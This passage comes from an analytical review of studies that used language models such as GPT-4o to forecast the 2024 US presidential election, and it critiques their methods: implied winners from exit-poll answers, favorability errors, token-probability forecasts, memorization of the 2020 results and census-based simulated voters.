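The idea is that all voters are a mixture of the candidates' voters. If a model's figures for all voters look much more like its figures for Trump voters than its figures for Harris voters, then it has implicitly given Trump the larger share of the electorate. To calculate that share, let $\mathbf{x}_{\text{all}}(t)$ be the list of percentages that the model predicted for all voters on day $t$, with one number for each possible answer. Let $\mathbf{x}_H(t)$, $\mathbf{x}_T(t)$ and $\mathbf{x}_B(t)$ be the matching lists for Harris,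 Trump and Biden voters. If everyone votes for one of the three, there should be shares $b_H$, $b_T$ and $b_B$ such that

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{all}}(t) = b_H\,\mathbf{x}_H(t) + b_T\,\mathbf{x}_T(t) + b_B\,\mathbf{x}_B(t)$$

The shares can't be negative and must sum to 1. The researchers solved for one set of shares per model and question, using the plain wording and every day from July 23 to November 5. They kept Biden because some models did not know he had withdrawn, and ran a second version with only Harris and Trump.

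With two candidates and one answer on one day, the solution is simple:

$$b_H = \frac{x_{\text{all}} - x_T}{x_H - x_T}$$

Here are two invented examples, in which a model predicts how many voters will answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question.

| | Solution exists | No solution |
|---|---|---|
| Harris voters | 60% | 50% |
| Trump voters | 20% | 42% |
| All voters | 38% | 30% |
| Implied Harris share | 45% | −150% |
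| Implied Trump share | 55% | 250% |

In the left column, Harris's share is (38 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 45 percent, so the model has implicitly predicted a Trump win. In the right column, the three predictions are inconsistent with each other. No mixture of groups at 50 and 42 percent can average 30 percent, so the formula returns impossible shares.

GPT-4o made this kind of error when asked whether voters expected life to be better for the next generation. It predicted a lower percentage of "better" answers among all voters than among Harris, Trump or Biden voters separately.

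The researchers tried two solvers for such cases. The first ignores the limits on the shares, discards the question if any share is negative, and otherwise rescales the shares to sum to 1. It would discard the right-hand example. The second, which they used for their main results, does not allow negative shares. It also rescales the result, and it discards a question only if it finds no feasible solution.

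The constrained solver can make a contradiction look like a forecast. If it minimizes squared error, it will give Harris 0 percent and Trump 100 percent in the right-hand example, because 42 percent is the closest it can get to 30. The appendix does not define exactly what counts as a solution, but the solver seems to accept approximate fits, since the main results include the question about the next generation, which the paper itself uses as an example of a question with no exact solution.

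### Did GPT-4o have a hidden prediction?

The winner implied by GPT-4o's answers depended on the topic. In the version with two candidates, its answers about issues mostly implied that Harris voters were more representative of the electorate, while its answers about the candidates, the federal government's performance and the next generation's prospects mostly implied that Trump voters were. Cen and colleagues conclude that models are not self-consistent and may be unreliable for forecasting.

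The answers are clearly inconsistent as a set, but they don't show that GPT-4o held two contradictory beliefs about who would win. It may have answered without assuming any particular winner. The researchers asked about each group in a separate prompt, so the model didn't have its figure for Harris voters available when it produced one for all voters. A person who wrote 164 percentages on separate cards without looking back would probably contradict themselves too.

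The method also magnifies small errors. An error in the figure for all voters changes the implied share by that error divided by the gap between the figures for the two candidates' voters. In the left-hand example the gap is 40 points, so raising the figure for all voters from 38 to 43 percent raises Harris's implied share from 45 to 57.5 percent and changes the winner. With a gap of only 8 points, the same change would move the implied share by more than 60 points. Even if the figures for both groups were exactly right and 40 points apart, the difference between a tie and Harris's actual two-party share would change the figure for all voters by only 0.3 points, too little to show up in predictions given as whole percentages.

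Noise alone is a less convincing explanation for the pattern by topic, since random errors should not separate issues from government performance. Something systematic is probably involved, though it could be an error about the groups of voters instead of a belief about the result. Suppose 30 percent of Harris voters, 60 percent of Trump voters and 45 percent of all voters call crime a major factor. Those figures imply a tie. If a model exaggerates the figure for Trump voters to 80 percent, Harris's implied share rises to 70 percent, because the figure for all voters is now closer to that for Harris voters. This fits GPT-4o's answers on crime, where its figures for all voters were closer to those for Harris and Biden voters. It fits climate change less well, because exaggerating how much Harris voters care about the climate should push the implied result toward Trump, but GPT-4o's answers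 there favored the Democrats.

The models may also have drawn on surveys of different populations. A prediction about "voters" could reflect polls of all adults, including people who don't vote, while a prediction about "those who vote for Donald Trump" could reflect polls of his supporters. Many Americans were unhappy with the federal government in 2024. A model whose training data reflected this would predict dissatisfaction among voters in general, so its predictions for them would resemble those for Trump voters even if it favored neither candidate to win.

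Researchers could separate these explanations with fairly little effort. They could ask about all the groups in a single prompt, which should remove contradictions caused by answering separately. They could compare each group's predicted answers with the actual exit polls to check whether GPT-4o exaggerates the groups' voting tendencies. They could also repeat every prompt many times and report a range for the implied share. Until someone runs these tests, the exit-poll method provides good evidence that GPT-4o's answers are inconsistent with each other, but only weak evidence of which candidate it predicted would win.

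### Limits and later monitoring

The researchers would have preferred to test chatbots, because most people use these models that way and chatbots often behave differently from the same models accessed by API. Message limits made this impractical with over 12,000 questions. Chatbots could also tailor answers to earlier conversations, so the researchers would have needed new accounts every day.

The fixed list of questions made answers comparable over time, but it kept the researchers from following up on surprising answers or searching for prompts that produced worse answers. The identity statements were also artificial, since few people state their race before asking about healthcare. A user's politics are more likely to show in the wording of a question or over a long conversation, and the study tested neither.

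All the models came out before July 2024, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024, but the API allowed too few requests for the researchers to add it. A reasoning model might check that its figures for all voters lie between its figures for each candidate's voters, at least when given them together, but the 2024 data cannot show whether newer models do this.

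Podimata, one of the senior researchers, told Kulp that studies like this should become a regular part of every U.S. election. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, likewise argue that policymakers and the public need continuous monitoring to understand how AI affects politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals by testing models with material from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics. Its developers again found that refusals differed between models and changed over time, often under undisclosed company policies.

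## Predicted favorability compared with opinion polls

Cen and colleagues used their exit-poll questions to infer which winner a model expected, and left checking the accuracy of the predicted answers to later work. Parikh and colleagues checked the answers about candidates' favorability. They found that the models greatly overestimated how many people liked Harris, while the errors about Trump were smaller and went in both directions. But other evidence from the same dataset gives some reason to doubt that the Harris errors were as large as reported.

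### The question and the polls

For the favorability prompt, each model had to predict the percentage of "voters" who would answer an exit-poll question with "Favorable", "Unfavorable" and "Omit". One version of the prompt was about Harris, and a matching version was about Trump.

The models replied in sentences, lists or ranges. The researchers used software to extract the percentage attached to each of the three labels, taking the midpoint of any range and rescaling the numbers to sum to 100 where necessary. They treated the "Omit" percentage as equivalent to the share of poll respondents who hadn't heard enough about the candidate or refused to answer.

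The study compared the predictions with five polls, which it describes in one passage as carefully selected and in another as a random draw from a larger archive.

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Method | Models' figures for Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | July 26–28 | 1,025 adults | Web | Too high |
| ABC News/Ipsos | August 23–27 | 2,496 adults | Web | Too high |
| Quinnipiac | August 23–27 | 1,611 likely voters | Phone | Too low |
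| Gallup | September 16–28 | 1,023 adults | Phone | Too low |
| CNN | October 20–23 | 1,704 registered voters | Web and phone | Too high |

### What the models predicted

Nine configurations gave usable figures for Harris, counting a model with and without web search as two. Averaged over the campaign, their predictions of her favorability were all higher than the polls. The median was about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the polls' average. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.0 Pro with web search came closest to the polls.

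Parikh and colleagues write that the Harris errors "routinely exceeded" 20 to 30 points for many models. This is hard to reconcile with their median error of 10 to 15 points across nine configurations, which means that at most four configurations were off by more than 20 points.

The highest and lowest predictions of Trump's favorability were only about 10 points apart. The predictions were typically 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls but above the other three, by as much as 10 to 15 points for ABC News/Ipsos. Because the same predictions were compared with every poll, the Quinnipiac and ABC News/Ipsos figures for Trump must have been roughly 15 points apart, even though both polls interviewed people on the same five days. Polls that far apart can't show whether a model was 5 points too high or 5 points too low.

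The two polls with higher figures for Trump used only telephones, and the other three used the web at least in part. People may find it easier to choose "no opinion" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer, but five polls are too few to show that this explains the difference.

### Long runs of identical answers

To check whether a few unusual days had distorted the averages, the researchers also computed seven-day rolling averages and looked at the weeks when each poll was conducted. The overestimate of Harris's favorability persisted.

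The daily predictions add less evidence than the number of days suggests, because many models repeated the same figures for days at a time. The study is therefore best thought of as a test of nine configurations, some sharing the same underlying model, from four companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search was one exception to the repetition, changing its figure for Trump almost daily.

### Did web access help?

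Parikh and colleagues found that web search made the models' favorability predictions more changeable but not consistently more accurate. News sites reported new favorability polls throughout the campaign, so web search should have made the task easy.

Only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be compared with and without search. Gemini 1.0 Pro did well with search but refused to answer about Harris without it, so the effect of search can't be measured. Perplexity's model always searched, so it has no search-free results for comparison. Many answers from models with search were also truncated, which further complicates the comparison. The results are decent evidence that connecting a 2024 model to Google did not reliably fix its errors, but weak evidence about web access in general or about newer models that search more competently.

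Even so, copying CNN's latest poll would have been more accurate than the median configuration. In three polls of registered voters, CNN (2024) put Harris's favorability at 39 percent in July, 45 percent in September and 41 percent in October. The final exit poll put it at 47 percent, so CNN's figures were 2 to 8 points too low, whereas the median configuration was about 13 points too high.

### The exit poll as a benchmark

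The abstract describes the study as a test against public opinion "as measured by exit polls", but all five benchmarks are pre-election surveys. Three of them surveyed all adults, including people who don't vote. In *2024 Race* (2024), Quinnipiac University Poll warned readers not to compare its results for likely voters even with its own earlier results for registered voters.

The choice of population probably changes the favorability figure by a few points at most. In June 2024, CNN reported Harris's favorability as 29 percent among adults and 32 percent among registered voters. Timing is a bigger problem because the models had to forecast opinion in November, so a prediction that Harris would gain support after July could differ from a July poll without being wrong.

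The natural benchmark is the exit poll that the models were asked to predict. In its final national results, 47 percent of voters viewed Harris favorably and 52 percent unfavorably, while 46 percent viewed Trump favorably and 53 percent unfavorably (Melamede, 2024, *More voters saw Trump as the candidate of change*, ABC News). Navigator Research found the same 47 to 52 split for Harris in its survey of 2024 voters. But a pre-election poll by Emerson College Polling, *53% have a favorable view of Harris, 49% favorable of Trump*, put her above 50 percent.

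The table shows how much the choice matters for the median prediction and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's September 23 prediction of 42 percent.

| Benchmark | Harris favorable | Error of a 60% prediction | Error of a 42% prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, October | 41% | +19 | +1 |
| CNN, September | 45% | +15 | −3 |
| Final exit poll | 47% | +13 | −5 |
| Emerson | 53% | +7 | −11 |

The median prediction is higher than all four polls, so the choice of poll can't explain the overestimate. Using the exit poll makes more difference for Trump. A prediction of 43 percent would be 2 points above CNN's October figure of 41 percent but 3 points below the exit poll's 46 percent.

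### Reasons to doubt the size of the Harris errors

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 42 percent is the only full reply about Harris that Parikh and colleagues print. It is an odd illustration of their finding because it was lower than both CNN's poll from the same week and the exit poll. The model gave the same percentages the next day, in a reply that Cen and colleagues quote as an example in which only the explanation after the percentages changed.

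Both claims can be true, because the finding is about averages over the whole campaign. But Claude's predictions on the other days would have to be much higher. If Claude predicted 42 percent for half the campaign, it would need to predict 68 percent for the other half to average 55 percent.

GPT-4o's result conflicts with earlier work more directly. Suppose it predicted that 80 percent of all voters, 95 percent of Harris voters and 10 percent of Trump voters would view Harris favorably. The formula for inferring a winner from exit-poll answers would then give Harris an implied vote share of (80 − 10)/(95 − 10), or 82 percent. Yet when Cen and colleagues applied their method to GPT-4o's answers about how voters felt about Harris, Trump voters appeared more representative of the electorate. Their questions about Harris also covered her job performance and temperament, so the two results aren't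 strictly contradictory, but both can hold only if GPT-4o answered the favorability question very differently from closely related ones.

One possible explanation is that the averages include some answers about particular groups of voters. The dataset contains the same favorability question for Harris voters, Biden voters and Trump voters, and the researchers' example of a range in a model's answer is "Favorable 95–90%", which would be plausible for a candidate's own supporters but not for the whole electorate. If a model predicted that Harris's favorability would be 47 percent among all voters, 95 among her own, 90 among Biden's and 5 among Trump's, the average would be 59, close to the reported median. The same mistake would lower Trump's figure, because two of the three groups are Democratic voters.

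This is a guess. Parikh and colleagues state that they used only prompts about voters in general. The range may also be an invented example, and mixing the four groups equally would not produce figures above 80 percent. The dataset is public, so anyone could check this by averaging Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's answers to the plain question. Until someone does, the claim that models overestimated Harris's favorability is plausible, but the figures of 60 and 80 percent deserve less confidence.

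### Models that did not answer

Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 gave no usable figures for Harris. Some of these models refused to predict, while others gave prose or extra categories that the software could not convert. The researchers also dropped the plain Google search results in the dataset.

Leaving these models out may have inflated the average, since models that decline to answer might also have given less extreme predictions. For example, if the nine configurations that answered averaged 62 percent and the three missing models would have averaged 45, the average for all twelve would be about 58 percent. The error against the exit poll would then fall from 15 points to 11.

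Refusals can't have reversed the overall finding, though. If all three missing models had underestimated Harris, nine of twelve would still have overestimated her.

Claude 3 Haiku refused only the Harris question, so the two candidates' results come from different sets of models, and part of any difference between them could reflect which models were included. In its refusal, Haiku described the question as "hypothetical". Its training data ended well before Harris became the nominee, so it may have treated a poll about her as a candidate as more speculative than one about Trump, who had already run twice. In that case, the refusal would reflect the limits of the training data rather than a political preference.

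It is also unclear whether the researchers used Haiku's answers about Trump. The listed exclusions leave ten configurations for Trump, but the researchers' chart shows nine. Adding or removing one model would not explain the large gap between the Harris and Trump errors, but a fair comparison of the candidates should use only models that answered both questions.

### Why favorability is not a vote forecast

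Harris's favorability in the exit poll was one point higher than Trump's, but she lost the popular vote. Melamede reports that 8 percent of voters disliked both candidates and that Trump won this group by 56 to 30 percent. These voters added about 2 points to his margin ($0.08 \times 26 \approx 2.1$), more than enough to offset Harris's advantage in favorability.

Harris also had higher favorability than Trump in Georgia and Wisconsin, two swing states he won. Georgia's exit poll had her at 48 percent favorable and Trump at 47, according to ABC News' *Your Voice Your Vote 2024*. ABC News' *Wisconsin Exit Poll* had her ahead by 46 to 44, but the 8 percent of voters who liked neither candidate chose Trump by 63 to 19.

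If $F$ is the share of voters with a favorable opinion of Harris and $U$ the share with an unfavorable one, her vote share is approximately

$$V = aF + bU$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fractions of each group that vote for her. In ABC News' *Pennsylvania Exit Poll*, $F$ was 45 percent, $U$ was 54 percent, $a$ was 0.98 and $b$ was 0.08, which gives 48.4 percent. With $F$ at 60 and $U$ at 39, the formula gives 61.9 percent. So an error of 15 points in favorability would become an error of 13.5 points in the vote, if the model also had the right values of $a$ and $b$.

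There is no reason to assume that overestimating Harris's favorability led the models to overestimate her vote share. The favorability prompts did not cover how people who liked Harris would vote, and the models' answers about the two candidates may be inconsistent. If GPT-4o predicted 80 percent favorable for Harris and around 40 percent for Trump, at least about 20 percent of voters would have to like both, but only 1 percent of voters in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin did. A model with such inconsistent answers could overestimate Harris's favorability by 30 points and still forecast a close race, or even a Trump win, when asked for vote shares directly.

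## State vote shares read from a model's output probabilities

In a paper dated November 4, 2024, the day before the election, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick asked GPT-4o directly for vote shares and computed a forecast from its token probabilities instead of sampled answers. They forecast 303 electoral votes for Harris and 235 for Trump, with a 95 percent chance of a Harris win. They had first tried simulated voters, but these almost all voted with the majority of their demographic group.

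### From token probabilities to electoral votes

The prompt described GPT-4o as "an impartial election prediction machine" and asked for one candidate's vote share in one state as a whole number. GPT-4o might give 47 a probability of 30 percent, 50 a probability of 50 percent and 52 a probability of 20 percent. The forecast share is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities, which is 49.5 percent in this example, and their spread represents the uncertainty.

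Reading the probabilities directly takes far fewer queries than sampling answers. An estimate from 100 sampled answers has a standard error of about 5 points when the true probability is 50 percent, whereas one query returns the probabilities themselves. Covering two candidates in 50 states and the District of Columbia takes 102 queries. However, commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens, so uncertainty computed from them is probably slightly too low, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes.

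The next step is to turn two distributions into a chance of winning the state. Let $h_i$ be the probability that Harris's share is $i$ percent, and $t_j$ the probability that Trump's is $j$ percent. The chance that her share exceeds his is

$$P(H>T)=\sum_{i=1}^{100} h_i \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} t_j$$

The table applies this to invented numbers. Each cell gives the probability of a pair of shares and the winner.

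| | Trump 47 (20%) | Trump 49 (60%) | Trump 51 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris 47 (30%) | 6%, tie | 18%, Trump | 6%, Trump |
| Harris 50 (50%) | 10%, Harris | 30%, Harris | 10%, Trump |
| Harris 52 (20%) | 4%, Harris | 12%, Harris | 4%, Harris |

Harris wins with a probability of 60 percent and Trump with 34 percent, and the remaining 6 percent is a tie.

Combining the states is harder, because 51 contests have more than two quadrillion possible sets of winners. A generating function avoids listing them. If Harris wins state $s$ with probability $p_s$ and the state has $v_s$ electoral votes, the function is

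$$G(x)=\prod_{s}\left[(1-p_s)+p_s x^{v_s}\right]$$

Once the brackets are multiplied out, the coefficient of $x^k$ is the probability that Harris gets exactly $k$ electoral votes. The sum of the coefficients from $x^{270}$ up is her chance of winning the presidency.

Suppose Harris has a 60 percent chance in Pennsylvania, which has 19 electoral votes, and a 45 percent chance in Georgia, which has 16. Then

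$$(0.4+0.6x^{19})(0.55+0.45x^{16})=0.22+0.18x^{16}+0.33x^{19}+0.27x^{35}$$

She has a 27 percent chance of winning both Pennsylvania and Georgia, a 33 percent chance of winning only Pennsylvania, an 18 percent chance of winning only Georgia, and a 22 percent chance of winning neither. If she has 257 electoral votes from other states, either state is enough, so her chance of winning the presidency is 78 percent. If she has 251, Georgia alone would leave her at 267, so she needs Pennsylvania and her chance is 60 percent.

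### Very accurate for 2020, wrong for 2024

For the 2020 election, the forecast shares missed the actual results by an average of 0.45 points for Biden and 0.44 for Trump. The largest misses were in New York, at about 4 points for each candidate, and in Kentucky, at 3.1 points for Biden.

But the 2020 election took place three years before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model had probably seen the results many times. The errors also suggest that it had memorized them. For Trump they were 0.1000 points in Arizona, 0.2000 in Florida and 0.3000 in California, Georgia and Ohio. Errors this close to exact tenths would result if the researchers used official shares with one decimal place and GPT-4o put nearly all its probability on a single whole number. For example, if the official share is 51.2 percent and nearly all the probability is on 51, the error is 0.2000. A forecast spread over several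 numbers would rarely produce an error so close to an exact tenth. Of the 51 errors for Trump, 24 are within 0.005 of an exact tenth, compared with about five expected by chance.

An accurate "forecast" of a past election is therefore no evidence of forecasting skill. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) make the general argument in *The Memorization Problem* that if a model was trained on data that includes the outcome, its answer is equally consistent with skill and recall, however accurate it is. They too tested GPT-4o, telling it to ignore everything after 2010 and asking whether U.S. economic growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent for later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40 percent of the time.

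The 2020 test shows that GPT-4o responded to the prompt as intended and that the researchers could recover numbers it had stored. They would have had little reason to try the method on 2024 if it had failed on 2020.

Token probabilities can also measure recall. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the stock rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the recall score was the combined probability of "up" and "down". Kodak's stock roughly quadrupled during trading on July 29, 2020, after news of a government loan, and the model assigned "up" a probability of 99.99 percent for that day. Average scores were well above zero throughout the training period and fell to nearly zero just after the training cutoff.

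The election prompt gave GPT-4o no "unknown" option, so it had to produce a number for Harris in 2024 just as it did for Biden in 2020. Adding one would have given the researchers a rough idea of how much of each answer was recall.

### A repeat of the 2020 map?

GPT-4o's forecast gives Harris 303 electoral votes. The Washington Examiner's *Judgment Day* reports the same total for a map in which every state votes as it did in 2020. That total is the same whether or not a forecaster splits the votes of Maine and Nebraska by district. The match suggests that GPT-4o mostly carried the previous result forward, but it doesn't prove it. A forecast that moved Georgia to Trump and North Carolina to Harris would also give her 303, since each state has 16 electoral votes.

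The prompt named one candidate and no opponent, which made the model more likely to carry the result forward. At GPT-4o's training cutoff, Harris was the running mate of a president seeking reelection, so a question about her share in 2024 could easily have prompted an answer about the Biden–Harris ticket. Outdated information may harm a forecast more than missing information. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compares models' forecasts with market prices and finds that confidently wrong recall of related past facts accounts for more of the disagreement than missing knowledge does.

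Bradshaw and colleagues also tested invented match-ups between politicians who had not faced each other, and most of the forecasts favored the Democrat. Nobody can check these forecasts, since the elections never took place, and some of the Democrats may simply have been stronger candidates. Another limitation is that, with the one-candidate wording, a Democrat's forecast share is the same against every Republican.

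The Democratic lean appeared in swing states but not in safe ones. GPT-4o may treat closely contested states differently, perhaps because so much text about them comes from campaigns and national news. But a small, uniform lean would look similar when measured by each candidate's chance of winning. If the uncertainty in a state's margin has a standard deviation of 3 points, adding 2 points to the Democrat's margin raises the chance of winning a tied state from 50 to about 75 percent, but changes almost nothing in a state where the Democrat trails by 25. Memory of the 2020 results could also produce the pattern, since Biden won six of the seven swing states. Separating these explanations requires comparing errors in vote share, which for 2024 became possible only after the election.

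### How the calculation exaggerates certainty

A 95 percent forecast can be reasonable and still fail, so Harris's loss doesn't by itself show that the number was wrong. But the forecast scored worse than a coin flip on a standard measure, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The forecast's score was 0.90, and a coin flip's is 0.25. Two flaws in the calculation would also have made the forecast overconfident even if every vote share had been well estimated.

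One flaw is that the researchers drew each candidate's share separately, so the two shares can add up to more than 100 percent. In the three-by-three example above, this happens with the pairs 50–51, 52–49 and 52–51, which together have a probability of 26 percent. The 2020 results contain a similar inconsistency in Kentucky, where the forecast was within 0.1 points for Trump but off by 3.1 for Biden, so the two shares together were about 3 points too high or too low.

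Larger models seem to predict state vote shares better. The researchers compared models with 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The smallest model's output barely differed between states or candidates. The 11-billion model favored the correct party in Alabama and California, but its shares for the two candidates rarely added up to most of the voters. Only the largest model gave shares that were consistent with each other.

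Drawing each candidate's share separately understates the uncertainty in the lead, even if the shares add up to about 100 on average. In a real two-candidate race, nearly every point Harris loses goes to Trump. If each share has a standard deviation of 1 point, her lead should therefore have a standard deviation of about 2 points, but separate draws give only 1.4. With an expected lead of 1 point, her chance of winning would be about 69 percent when the shares move in opposite directions and 76 percent with separate draws. Asking for the two-party share avoids this problem because it needs only one distribution per state.

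Treating the states as independent probably matters more. The multiplication in the generating function is valid only if a surprise in Pennsylvania doesn't make one in Michigan more or less likely. But an error that leads a forecaster to overestimate Harris in one swing state, such as missing a national shift toward Trump, will usually lead them to overestimate her in the others.

If Harris has a 60 percent chance of winning each of seven states and the results are independent, she has a 71 percent chance of winning at least four. If the states all move together, she wins either all seven or none, so that chance is 60 percent. The difference is larger for the probability that Trump wins all seven, as he did. It is 40 percent if the states move together, but only 0.16 percent, or about 1 in 610, if they are independent.

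Treating states as independent can turn a modest edge in each into near-certainty overall. If Harris starts with the 226 electoral votes she actually won and has the same chance in each of the seven swing states, a chance of about 78 percent in each gives her a 95 percent chance of winning the presidency when the states are independent. If all seven always went the same way, her overall chance would be 78 percent. GPT-4o's chances would have varied from state to state, so this example does not correct its forecast, but the independence assumption alone could have produced a large part of the forecast's certainty.

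Forecasters can fix this by adding a shared national error. They draw one error that shifts every state in the same direction, add a smaller separate error for each state, count the electoral votes and repeat thousands of times. The size of the shared error is hard to choose. GPT-4o's answers about individual states contain no information about it, so forecasters would have to estimate it from the errors of past forecasts.

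### Do token probabilities measure belief?

This method assumes that the probabilities GPT-4o assigns to whole numbers represent uncertainty about the vote. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that they generally don't. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the best prediction for any toss is heads, so a model trained to give the best answer should assign "heads" a probability near 100 percent. It would answer "60 percent" only if asked for the chance of heads.

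By this argument, a model that must name one whole number for Harris's share should put nearly all its probability on its best guess, however uncertain the election is. If GPT-4o did so for both candidates, the formula would give Harris a chance of nearly 0 or 100 percent in every state where its best guesses for the two candidates differed. Any remaining spread might come from incomplete training or from language habits, such as a preference for round numbers. The central estimate could still be good, but the 95 percent figure also depends on the spread, so it needs a much stronger assumption.

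Experiments support this concern. In a test with biased coins, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that token probabilities matched the bias much less closely than distributions the models stated in words. Sequences of 30 simulated flips written out by the models also matched it better than token probabilities did. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports a related gap when three models predicted how particular groups would answer the World Values Survey. On 37 percent of the questions, the answer with the highest token probability differed from the one given the largest share in words. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) considered using the probabilities of tokens such as "5%" and "10%", but instead asked for a probability in ordinary text, partly because token probabilities can be poorly calibrated.

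Philosophers have raised a similar objection. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that these probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) adds that a model can split its probability among several ways of saying yes, so the probability of "Yes" alone would understate its confidence. Bradshaw and colleagues mostly avoid the second problem by requiring a whole number, since there are few other ways to write 49.

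Models may still have something resembling beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number per case could explain a model's answers to 16 differently worded requests. The cases involved kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of these models. But they also find that probabilities stated in words measure belief well, which supports asking GPT-4o for Harris's chance in Pennsylvania more than computing it from token probabilities.

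Researchers could easily compare the two methods directly by asking a model for each candidate's chance of winning a state, computing the same chance from its token probabilities, and checking which is better calibrated. They would need many contests held after the training cutoff, preferably from different years and countries, because the 51 results from one presidential election are too closely related to count as 51 independent tests.

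### Stated estimates and a history-only baseline

Models still leaned toward Harris when asked to give their estimates in words. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models for her vote share in each state and supplied that state's results from 1976 to 2020. The models reasoned step by step, and the researchers took the median of 30 answers. They report an overall bias toward Democrats. Their example map gives Trump only 194 electoral votes, but it comes from Llama 2 7B, which had the largest error of the ten. It is therefore weak evidence of how far the stronger models leaned.

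The best models in that study, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, had no information about the campaign and missed Harris's share by an average of about 5 percent of its value, or 2.4 points in a state where she got 48 percent. Copying Biden's 2020 share in each state from the prompt would also have given an average error of about 5 percent.

*Matching-LLM* (2024) directly compares a language model's predictions with past election results. The model alone predicted the wrong winner in eight states, including Georgia and Nevada, which Trump won, and Minnesota, Virginia and Rhode Island, which Harris won. The errors in opposite directions nearly canceled, so the predicted electoral vote count was off by only about seven. Combining the model with historical data changed which swing states the forecast got right, but it did not predict more states correctly than the historical data alone.

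## Simulated voters built from census and survey data

Bradshaw and colleagues abandoned simulated voters because nearly all of them voted with the majority of their demographic group. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem and tried to solve it with a better prompt. Given only each persona's demographics, GPT-4o underestimated Trump's 2024 vote share by 21 points on average. The underestimate fell to 3 points when the model first inferred the persona's ideology. But the individual voters were much less realistic than this total, and the improved version still predicted the wrong winner in most of the swing states.

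### A synthetic population

The U.S. Census Bureau publishes data on the residents of small areas mostly as totals. It might report that 30 percent of an area's residents have a degree and 20 percent earn over $100,000 without showing how many fall into both groups. Yu and colleagues started from the 2023 American Community Survey, which covers 242,338 of these areas, and used a method called SynC to invent individuals who match its totals.

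For each invented resident, SynC draws one random number per trait, with the numbers correlated so that traits such as education and income tend to go together. It converts each number to a percentile, then looks up the value at that percentile in the resident's area. For trait $d$ in area $m$,

$$Z \sim N(0,\Sigma), \qquad u_d = \Phi(Z_d), \qquad X_{m,d} = F_{m,d}^{-1}(u_d)$$

where $\Sigma$ sets the correlations, $\Phi$ converts a number to a percentile and $F_{m,d}$ is the distribution of the trait in that area. For example, a resident at the 80th percentile for both education and income might have a bachelor's degree and $90,000 a year in one area, and some college and $55,000 in another.

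The researchers built a synthetic copy of all 340 million U.S. residents. Each persona has an age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, education, occupation, place of residence, household size and income, but no party, religion or past vote. These traits come from census counts rather than being written by a language model. The researchers sampled at least 4,269 personas per state, which gives a margin of error of 1.5 points. This margin covers only chance differences in which personas were drawn, not errors in the model's answers for them.

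The sample also represents residents rather than voters. Older and more educated people vote at higher rates, and the sampling method does not adjust for this.

### Three prompts

The first prompt listed a persona's traits and the year, and asked whether the persona would vote Democratic, vote Republican or have no preference. The second added the parties' policy agendas and the candidates' backgrounds, taken from Ballotpedia. A different model, Llama 3.1 405B, summarized this material because the researchers found its summaries more balanced than GPT-4o's.

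The third prompt had two steps. First, the model received the persona's traits and the party agendas and placed the persona on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. Then it received that label along with everything in the second prompt, and chose a vote. For example, the model might label a 58-year-old electrician in rural Georgia "somewhat conservative" and then use that label when choosing the electrician's vote.

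The idea came from tests on the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey that records how its respondents voted. *Towards More Accurate US Presidential Election via Multi-step Reasoning* (Yu, Weng and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by largely the same team, found that GPT-4o's predictions for respondents shifted sharply when the prompt left out their ideology.

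| Trump's two-party share among ANES respondents | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents' reported votes | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| First prompt | 63.3% | 30.1% |
| Second prompt | 66.4% | 10.0% |
| Third prompt, respondents' own ideology | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Third prompt, inferred ideology | 48.4% | not tested |

The low 2020 figures measure support for Trump, as the companion paper makes clear, although one passage in the main paper labels them Democratic support.

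With the first two prompts, GPT-4o overestimated Trump in 2016 and Biden in 2020. Its training data included both results, which may have biased its predictions toward the winner. A fixed lean toward Democrats can't explain both errors, since it would have lowered Trump's share in both years.

The third prompt's prediction was nearly exact for 2016, but for 2020 it was still almost 6 points too high for Trump, even though GPT-4o had the respondents' own ideology. The researchers compared only the vote totals. The most useful comparison would have been how many individual votes GPT-4o got right, which they could have counted because each persona copied a real person whose vote was known.

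### Measuring the error

For the state simulations, Yu and colleagues compared the Republican two-party share in the simulation with the official one. If $P(s)$ is the simulated share in state $s$, $R(s)$ the actual share and $E(s)$ the state's number of electoral votes, the weighted absolute error is

$$\text{WAE} = \frac{\sum_s E(s)\,|P(s)-R(s)|}{\sum_s E(s)}$$

The bias metric is the same formula without the absolute value:

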